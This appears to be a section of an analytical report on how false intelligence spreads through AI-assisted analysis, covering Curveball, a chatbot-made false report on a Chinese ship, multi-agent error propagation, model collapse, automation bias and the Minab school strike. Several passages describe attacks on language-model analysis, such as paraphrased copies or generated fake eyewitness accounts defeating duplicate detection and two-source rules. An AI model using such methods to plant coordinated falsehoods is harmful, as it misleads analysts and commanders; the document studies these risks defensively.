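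Some of the other corroboration was weak for a different reason. CIA analysts pointed out that buildings stood where Curveball had said they were. A sceptical CIA officer replied that this showed only that he had been there. Someone who knew the site could describe its buildings whether or not he was lying about weapons, so this evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1. She also suggested that he could have taken some of his information from public sources. If so, analysts who found the same details in those sources had not independently confirmed his story.

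After the invasion, the reasoning became openly circular. Troops found two trailers, which the CIA described in May 2003 as probable mobile weapons plants. Curveball identified parts in photographs of the trailers that were similar to those he had described. His identification supported the CIA's interpretation of the trailers, which in turn supported his story. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen. The CIA did not recall Curveball's reports until May 2004.

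The other three sources are not known to have copied Curveball, so this was not entirely circular reporting. The claim that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger fits the definition better. An allied service sent the CIA three reports about the supposed deal. The CIA later concluded that this reporting rested on forged documents, so the three reports stemmed from one forgery and did not corroborate one another.

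### What language models make easier

Copies often share wording, which helps analysts and software recognise them. A common program splits each article into overlapping strings of five words and counts how many strings two articles share. Metales and colleagues tested such a program on 200 news articles. When they edited copies of the articles as a local paper might, by removing the agency credit and cutting the end, the program matched 92 percent of the copies to their originals.

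They then asked a language model to rewrite the same articles as another newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. The program matched none of the 200 rewrites, and none of those by two other models. Translation should defeat this method just as completely, because a Russian article and its English version share no five-word strings. Software that compares names and numbers instead of word strings did much better on the rewrites, so it is a possible defence.

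Even a good detector can fail if the attacker sends enough copies. Suppose that an agency accepts a claim only when it has two independent sources, and its software recognises each copy with a probability of 0.92. If the attacker sends ten copies, the chance that the software misses at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

The missed copy then counts as the second source. This calculation assumes that the software's misses are independent of one another.

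A language model can also write reports that do not copy one another. An attacker could ask for ten eyewitness accounts of the same invented explosion, each with a different name, viewpoint and set of details. No account is the original, so comparing the texts may not reveal that one person requested them all. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that required two separate sources accepted every lie that two sources had coordinated on without copying each other. They describe this as an unsolved problem.

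Analysis software can also hide a shared origin. As with three chatbots that all find the same false notice, agreement between AI agents means less if they share a model, document collection or tool, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). A model may also learn a false claim in training and then retrieve a page that repeats it, so that the page seems to confirm what it had learned. In the same paper, models adopted a source's errors more often when those errors matched wrong answers they already tended to give.

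### Whether models discount copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models to judge each one true or false. Because the people did not exist, the models had to rely on the reports they received. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model judged true.

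| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

A model that discounted copies correctly would accept a claim no more often from three copies of a report than from one. The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, clearly accepted claims more often from three copies, even with a note identifying them as reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise in acceptance was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. An attacker may therefore have more success against a better model by paraphrasing a report than by copying it exactly.

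Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets as well as to repetition, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. When given the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people. It should have accepted claims as often as it did with a single report, but it seems to have treated the note as a warning that the claim was false.

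These results apply most directly to data voids, because prior knowledge provided some protection. When phi4 judged false claims about well-known facts, it accepted 7 percent without a report and 24 percent after three copies of one. All four models are older than the current leading ones.

Newer models can do much better when the prompt explains how the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues gave models problems in which two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability for every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of that probability in all but one or two of 2,976 problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three identical reports from one source almost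 as much weight as three independent ones.

An intelligence file seldom gives the correlation between its reports. When Shao and colleagues replaced the figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. That standard is too strict for a model without the exact figures. Opus also gave agreeing reports only modestly too much weight at the one level of dependence for which the researchers report its weighting. Still, the test shows that these models' near-perfect scores depended on information that analysts usually lack.

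A simple instruction to count each source once did not solve the problem. It improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction faithfully and lost accuracy whenever later reports contained new evidence.

Models also vary in how much they use information about a report's origin. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models with stories in which two messengers passed on either the same original record or two separate ones. Switching between the two versions changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3 points. But in another set of stories, which also varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of their evidence, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. So a model that passes one such test may still ignore a shared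 origin in a file arranged differently.

Medical research provides a more realistic test, because several genuine papers often report on one clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognise papers as coming from the same trial and still give them too much combined weight. Intelligence reports pose a similar difficulty when one informant's statements appear in several documents with different details. Even if a model correctly tells an analyst that two reports share a source, its summary may still give them too much weight.

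## How errors pass from model to report to database

A false claim can spread widely from a single source. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's wrong answer became an intelligence report that circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board the ship when officials found the mistake.

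### The report on the Chinese ship

Everything publicly known about the incident comes from a CNN story of 18 September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which other outlets retold. CNN's sources were anonymous. Four said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. One source called the report "entirely false". The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters involved did not respond to CNN.

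CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or which chatbot the analyst had used. None of the accounts mentions an adversary planting false data. The case is therefore evidence of how far an accidental error can spread, but it can't be used to estimate how often an enemy could cause one.

The process started with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. A manifest lists declared cargo, so the analyst may have had no direct observation of the goods. The analyst, who worked for special operations command, asked a chatbot about this intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and misidentified the material.

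The Indian Express describes this step differently, saying that the analyst fed both kinds of material to the chatbot. An analyst who chose the inputs would at least have known what they were, but if the software searched the government's files by itself, the analyst may never have read the intercepts behind the answer. In CNN's wording, as quoted in Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the chatbot combined the material.

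Either way, combining the evidence could hide how weak each piece was. In an invented example, a company website might show that a firm on the manifest makes industrial valves, and an intercepted call might mention a customer in the nuclear industry. Neither shows that this ship is carrying valves for a bomb programme. But if the two are combined into one sentence claiming that it is, a reader cannot tell which part came from which source.

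The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The new format implied that a trained person had weighed the sources, but it added no evidence about the cargo. The rewriting may also have removed a warning from the chatbot's first answer, though no published account says whether there was one.

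The report's readers had neither the manifest nor the chatbot conversation in front of them. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely at the intelligence, shortly before the operation was due to start, which suggests that the report did not make the use of AI clear. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake by checking the underlying information. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said which checks, if any, took place before the report reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the evidence.

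One source told CNN that similar AI "hallucinations", meaning confident but invented answers, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but didn't say how many. The ship case became public because the error got so far, so it is a poor guide to typical chatbot errors, which a colleague may catch within hours.

### How qualifiers and disagreements disappear

A summary has to leave something out, and qualifiers are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them. Once cut, they rarely come back, since a later writer who sees only the summary has no reason to add a doubt. If each rewrite has an 80 percent chance of keeping a qualifier, the chance that it survives four rewrites is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

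Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured a version of this problem in science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, they compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts and looked for conclusions broader than the scientists' own, such as a statement about all patients based on a study of some. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. Those models are now old, and scientific papers differ from intelligence reports, but an analyst who asks for a short summary sets a similar task.

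A database can drop a qualifier even when nobody rewrites the report. If a ship's record has a field for cargo but none for certainty, the software will store "possibly centrifuge parts" as "centrifuge parts". A later search for ships carrying centrifuge parts will return this ship along with ships on which inspectors found such parts.

Uncertainty can also vanish between steps when every step looks fairly safe. Suppose that there is a 90 percent chance that the manifest describes an item correctly. If it does, there is an 80 percent chance that the item is suitable for nuclear work, and if it is suitable, a 70 percent chance that the buyer wants it for weapons. The chance that all three are true is

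0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

Every step in a report's reasoning can be likely even when the conclusion is not. If a different program or person handles each of the three steps and treats the previous answer as a fact, the last one will report its own step's 70 percent as the probability of the whole conclusion.

Disagreement between sources can disappear in the same way. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models plan military action when their information is incomplete or contradictory. Nine models acted as commanders in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each plan received a score between 0 and 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of the commander's own troops.

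The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information. When the researchers deleted 40 percent of the sentences, its score fell to 0.74. When they instead replaced 40 percent of the tactical data points with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, its score fell to 0.48, lower than the 0.52 it scored with 60 percent of the sentences missing. The score of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

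Li and colleagues read the plans and found that the models tended to follow one line of reporting and ignore the reports that contradicted it. A commander who received such a plan would not learn that the sources had disagreed. Losing that disagreement may be more dangerous than the low score, because a contradiction is one of the few signs of planted data that a person could notice without special tools.

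There is reason for some caution about the scores. The conflicting reports replaced correct ones, so even a careful officer would probably have lost marks, and the paper gives no human score for comparison. Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did the marking with a checklist. The detailed comparison with human experts covers only 27 scenarios and concerns legal violations, not the quality of the plans. The paper also dates all its tests to January and February 2026, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the tested models, until March.

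No WARBENCH scores for newer models seem to have been published. Claude Opus 5.5 might do better, since it combined reports almost perfectly in tests by Shao and colleagues when the prompt stated how reliable the reports were. However, the WARBENCH scenarios do not give reliability figures.

### When one model's output is another's input

In the ship case, a person carried the answer from one use of AI to the next, but newer systems can do this automatically. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, for example by searching, running code and reading the results. Developers often divide a large task among several agents, and each may treat another's output as fact.

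The effect of ordinary, accidental errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. If n agents each write one part of a report, each part has a probability p of being wrong, and one wrong part spoils the whole, then

P(wrong report) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four agents each produce one part of a report, and each part has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the report is wrong 18.5 percent of the time, or 3.7 times as often as a single part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that this ratio cannot exceed the number of agents. A coordinator who checks the parts and fixes three-quarters of the errors lowers the report's error rate to 4.9 percent.

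The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If all four agents retrieve the same planted page, their parts may be wrong in the same way, and a coordinator checking for inconsistencies will find none.

Measurements from real agent systems are harder to interpret. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning in a video game and fixing software. Every arrangement had the same tools and roughly the same amount of computation.

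Their best-known result is that independent agents, whose answers a program simply joins together, "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. The table compares them with the share of tasks that each arrangement failed, calculated from the average success rates.

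| Arrangement | Amplification figure | Failed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0 |
| Agents that debate one another | 7.8 | 52.3 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 54.8 |

A single agent failed more than half of the tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often, and the other teams did about as well as one agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on performance. The figure's practical meaning is also unclear, since independent agents took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent.

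*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* quotes the 17.2 without this explanation. The figure appears beside the paper's theorem, where error amplification means a ratio of failure probabilities, so a reader could easily assume that the 17.2 is such a ratio.

On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent, because the team's agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. On the planning game, where each move depended on the last, the same kind of team did half as well as a single agent. Much intelligence work involves both kinds of task, since analysts gather information from separate sources and then reason step by step.

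Kim and colleagues also measured how often an agent left out something established earlier that it needed for the current step. The rate was 24.1 percent for independent agents and 8.3 percent with a coordinator. A dropped qualifier is one such omission. However, nobody planted false data in these tests, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier.

A coordinator can also make matters worse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes the spread of an error among agents with mathematics borrowed from the study of epidemics:

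s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] · s(t)

Here s(t) lists how far each agent has taken up the error at step t, and the matrix A records which agents read one another's messages. In models of this type, β is the rate at which the error passes along a link, and δ is the rate at which agents correct it. I is the identity matrix, which carries over whatever was not corrected. The error grows at first if

β · ρ(A) > δ

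where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, is higher when the agents are more densely linked. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ(A) is 4, so correction has to be at least four times as strong as transmission to stop the error from growing. The formula applies only to the early stage. Later, growth slows because few unaffected agents are left.

In the experiments, errors spread quickly when the agents were highly connected or communicated through a hub, and more slowly when communication was decentralised. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found the lowest amplification with a central coordinator. The likely explanation is that a coordinator at the hub may stop one agent's mistake by comparing the agents' work, but passes any false claim it accepts to every agent.

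### Wrong outputs that come back as background

An error can outlast the task that produced it if someone saves the output. If nobody had checked the report on the Chinese ship, an analyst asking about the same shipping company a month later might have retrieved it. A new report could then have mentioned the company's "previous nuclear shipments", and a search would have returned two documents instead of one, increasing confidence in the claim without adding evidence.

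Retrieval software may even rank the model's summary above the original evidence, because a summary written to answer one analyst's question will often closely match the next analyst's question. The original intercept may be a fragment of conversation that never mentions the ship by name. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, attackers got the same advantage by pasting the expected question into their texts.

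A simple model shows how such errors build up. Let eₖ be the share of entries in a database that are wrong after cycle k, where a cycle might be a day's or a week's reporting. Each cycle adds a share a of new errors and carries over a share g of the old ones:

eₖ = a + g · eₖ₋₁

If g is less than 1, the error rate approaches a limit:

e = a / (1 − g)

With 2 percent new error per cycle, the error rate approaches 4 percent when g is 0.5 and 20 percent when g is 0.9. Starting from a clean database with g at 0.9, the error rate is 2 percent after one cycle and 13 percent after ten, and it takes 22 cycles to pass 18 percent. A test in the first weeks would make the system look much more accurate than it will later be.

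The share g depends on how much old output the system reuses and how many errors reviewers catch before reuse. If the system reuses everything and reviewers catch 10 percent of the errors in each cycle, g is 0.9. If they catch 20 percent, g is 0.8 and the limit falls from 20 percent to 10 percent. Better checking therefore helps most in systems that recycle the most errors. By the same arithmetic, a planted falsehood with a 90 percent chance of surviving each cycle will stay in the system for ten cycles on average.

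The model treats a and g as constant, although new errors may become more common during heavy fighting and reviewers may improve with practice. It also treats all errors as equally likely to survive, although a false claim about a busy port will probably attract more scrutiny than one about an obscure warehouse. Most importantly, it assumes that each old error leads, on average, to less than one error in the next cycle, but a wrong entry that analysts cite in three new reports may lead to three.

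In that case g is greater than 1 and the limit no longer exists. The number of wrong entries grows until people intervene or the error has reached every document it can affect. The epidemic model has the same threshold, with (1 − δ) + β · ρ(A) in place of g. No armed force has published a measurement of g for its databases, so the percentages here illustrate the mechanism rather than estimate its size.

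Corrections lower g only if they reach every copy, and the fabricator notice issued before the Iraq war did not reach all of them. A modern system may hold the original report, several AI summaries of it, and a database entry extracted from one summary, and allies may have been sent other versions. Deleting the original leaves the others in place unless each one records where it came from. It is unclear from the accounts of the Chinese ship whether every copy of that report was found and withdrawn.

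### Models trained on the output of models

Stored errors can become more permanent if a developer uses the database to train the next model. Researchers have studied this as model collapse, mostly in settings without an adversary. In model collapse, models get worse over several generations because each one learns partly or wholly from text or images made by earlier ones.

The basic cause is sampling. A model might learn from a collection in which 1 percent of reports describe a rare event, such as an enemy moving bridging equipment to a river before an attack. Even if the model learns this rate perfectly, the chance that none of the next 100 reports it writes mentions the event is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, a new model trained only on those 100 reports cannot recover the event. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer events. This kind of loss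 is a particular concern for an intelligence service because warnings of attack often depend on something unusual.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, showed the effect in a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. Later generations produced improbable text more often and strayed from the original subject. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

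Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the worst results came from throwing the original data away. Developers normally add new data to the old. They analysed linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the expected error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If each generation instead trains on the original data plus everything generated since, the error after n generations is

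E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where E₁ is the first generation's error. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models and image generators agreed with this, as errors kept rising when new data replaced the old and stayed under control when it was added.

Keeping the original data therefore limits the damage considerably, but it doesn't make synthetic data harmless. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data still helps.

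The mathematics also assumes that each generation adds fresh random noise. Such noise partly averages out over a large collection, but a false claim repeated in the same words does not. If a military keeps every old report, as the research on collapse would recommend, it also keeps the false ones, and the next model will train on them again.

The most important data for an armed force to keep is data that no model produced, such as original images, intercepts and hand-assigned labels. Developers can use it to train a new model without relying on an old model's conclusions, and to check a suspicious conclusion against its source. These files are also the largest, so a service short of storage may be tempted to delete them and keep only the summaries.

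## How analysts and commanders act on a false assessment

An analyst usually has to approve a target, or a commander has to order a strike, before a false database entry leads to an attack. Either could notice the error. Whether they do depends partly on how much they trust the software and whether they have the time and evidence to check its output.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the person to doubt it. It takes two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving a target the software labelled a barracks when the photograph shows a market. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alarm. If an officer had no other evidence, accepting a wrong answer is a mistake but not automation bias, and more scepticism might not have helped.

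People can also distrust software that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

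A system's confidence score may not show how accurate it is, and therefore how much it should be trusted. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program reported 90 percent confidence but was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, according to Air Force Times. The general who described the program blamed its training data.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A planted falsehood may therefore do the most harm in a system that is nearly always right, because its users have little reason to keep checking its output.

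### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. They practiced on five pictures and were then tested on ten, each shown for 10 or 7 seconds with some features partly or fully hidden.

In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

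The comparison group came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who ran the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's quiz questions on AI correctly. For the comparison with West Point, the researchers selected 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

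In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. Across all of these trials, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

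The adjustment for practice scores matters because people who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, but the public got only 52 percent, about what guessing would produce.

Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 percent respectively. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, but this result is weaker. They counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting correct advice. The public's total of 1,592 trials is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560), so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

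Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. The researchers see this as a sign of well-judged trust. However, the testing description made no such difference in the young comparison group, and it did in Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, so military training may not explain the result. In this experiment, advice from a source described as extensively tested was also no more likely to be right.

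The study cannot show that training made the cadets more careful. They were volunteers from one American academy, not yet officers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more familiar.

An experiment with hypothetical tasks can show whether wrong advice causes wrong decisions, because the researchers know the right answer and decide who gets which advice. It is a poor guide to how often this happens in war. Participants in the experiment decided alone, with the evidence on the screen and no lives at risk. An officer in a headquarters may be tired, may have a superior waiting for an answer, and may have to open another program to see the original photograph. Real stakes could also make people more careful.

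The experiment did not measure errors of omission either. Kahn and colleagues add that an army's procedures can cause harm even when its staff are unbiased, if those procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies.

### How a small rise in false alarms changes a target list

Software that screens a large population can produce mostly wrong results even when its error rate looks low. Suppose that a program screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 are enemy fighters. It finds 90 percent of the fighters, or 450 people. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,500 others, or 995 people. The share of flags that are right is

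450 / (450 + 995) ≈ 31%

Now suppose that planted data raises the false-positive rate, the share of other people whom the program wrongly flags, from 1 to 2 percent.

| | Before the planted data | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Others flagged | 995 | 1,990 |
| Flags that are right | 31% | 18% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all 100,000 people whom the program sorts correctly, falls by only one percentage point. A tester who looks only at that figure might not notice that the list now contains almost a thousand more people who are not fighters.

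To restore the first result, a human reviewer would have to remove 995 of the 1,990 wrong names, or half of them, without removing any fighters. A hurried reviewer will probably remove some fighters too. If d is the share of fighters removed by mistake, the share of errors the reviewer must catch to bring the list back to 31 percent is

0.5 + 0.5d

A reviewer who wrongly clears 20 percent of the fighters therefore has to catch 60 percent of the errors. The reviewer also has less time for each name, because the list has grown from 1,445 names to 2,440. If the staff had a minute per name before, they now have 36 seconds.

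Catching half of the errors may be harder than the West Point experiment suggests. Cadets in that experiment seldom followed wrong advice, but they could compare the advice with a picture. A reviewer who sees only a name, a score and a summary of phone records may have nothing to compare. If the summary includes the planted data, that data will seem to support the flag.

Commanders also influence the false-positive rate, because they decide how high a score must be before the software flags someone. Early reports on Israel's Lavender said that officers had only seconds to review each person. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. An adversary's data could add to the errors that this choice already permits.

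Planted data could instead hide fighters. If the program found 80 percent of them rather than 90, with the false-positive rate still at 1 percent, 29 percent of the flags would be correct, almost the same share as before. Reviewers couldn't catch the 50 newly missed fighters because their names would never reach the list.

The damage also depends on how an army uses the flags. A list on which 31 percent of the flags are correct could be useful for deciding whom to investigate further. If the army treated every flagged person as a target, more than two-thirds of the people on the list would be wrongly marked for attack, even before anyone planted false data.

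### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

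The strike shows how stale data can lead to deaths when a military acts on it quickly. It is not a case of disinformation. No public account suggests that anyone planted false data, and the school operated openly, with its own website.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2018 show brightly painted structures and a football field, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

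An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

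The analyst's note never reached the commanders, but other warnings did. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. These warnings were about the age of the records, and the published accounts do not say that the commanders knew the building was a school.

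AI's part in the strike is less clear. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites anonymous officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Many outlets have repeated its findings, but their reports add little independent evidence. The officials said some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence.

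If that is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alarm from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. CNN's account suggests that commanders made the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to correct warnings and bypassing them. Both accounts could be true, since people in the same headquarters may trust one program and override another.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.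 This suggests that the earlier version did not make the check that some staff expected.

Former military officials quoted by Air Force Times blamed humans, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether the school was one of them.

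The Pentagon has not published its findings. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but in October advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That finding is not binding and does not establish what AI contributed.

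Secrecy may also have slowed the correction of other records. Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

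President Trump suggested, without evidence, that images showing fragments of an American missile at the school could be "AI generated". People who know that convincing fakes exist can cite their existence to dismiss genuine evidence.

### How haste and a familiar format weaken checking

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This left less time to finalise targets, officials told the Los Angeles Times. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing whether each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in minutes with Maven's help, according to Zee News. The Pentagon had cut the staff of its teams for reducing civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

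A small rate of error can make a disaster likely when the number of targets is large. Suppose that 0.5 percent of 1,000 target records are dangerously wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors. One wrong strike is then the expected result, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.2)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If reviewers rush and catch only 50 percent of the errors, the expected number of wrong strikes rises to 2.5 and the chance of at least one rises to 92 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the errors are independent. If many records are wrong for the same reason, such as a skipped update, wrong strikes may come in clusters.

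American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind each target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it before the Minab strike. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A commander who wants careful checks may therefore lack enough trained people to make them.

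Under time pressure, officers are more likely to trust a record because it is in the standard format. A target record has the same fields whether someone verified the site last week or ten years ago. An officer who has read hundreds of sound records learns that colleagues have usually checked anything in this format. Relying on the format is sensible when there is no time to reopen the evidence for every target, but it fails when a report has the standard format and nobody has checked it, as in the Chinese ship case, where AI produced the finished report.

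If a large share of target records carries a warning about age, commanders can't use the warning to tell which records are dangerous, and checking every flagged record would delay the whole operation. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. Having too many warnings may help explain why commanders bypassed them before the strikes on Iran, but it would not justify the decision.

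### How a false warning could lead to war

Minab happened in a war that had already begun. A false warning of attack might help to start one, because leaders do not have to believe a warning fully before they respond to it. Let p be the probability that an attack is coming, L the loss that a response would prevent if the attack is real, and C the cost of responding if it is not. Responding is then the better choice if

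p · L > (1 − p) · C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, the threshold is 5 percent. An adversary who wants to provoke a needless response would only have to make an attack seem possible, which takes less convincing evidence than making it seem likely.

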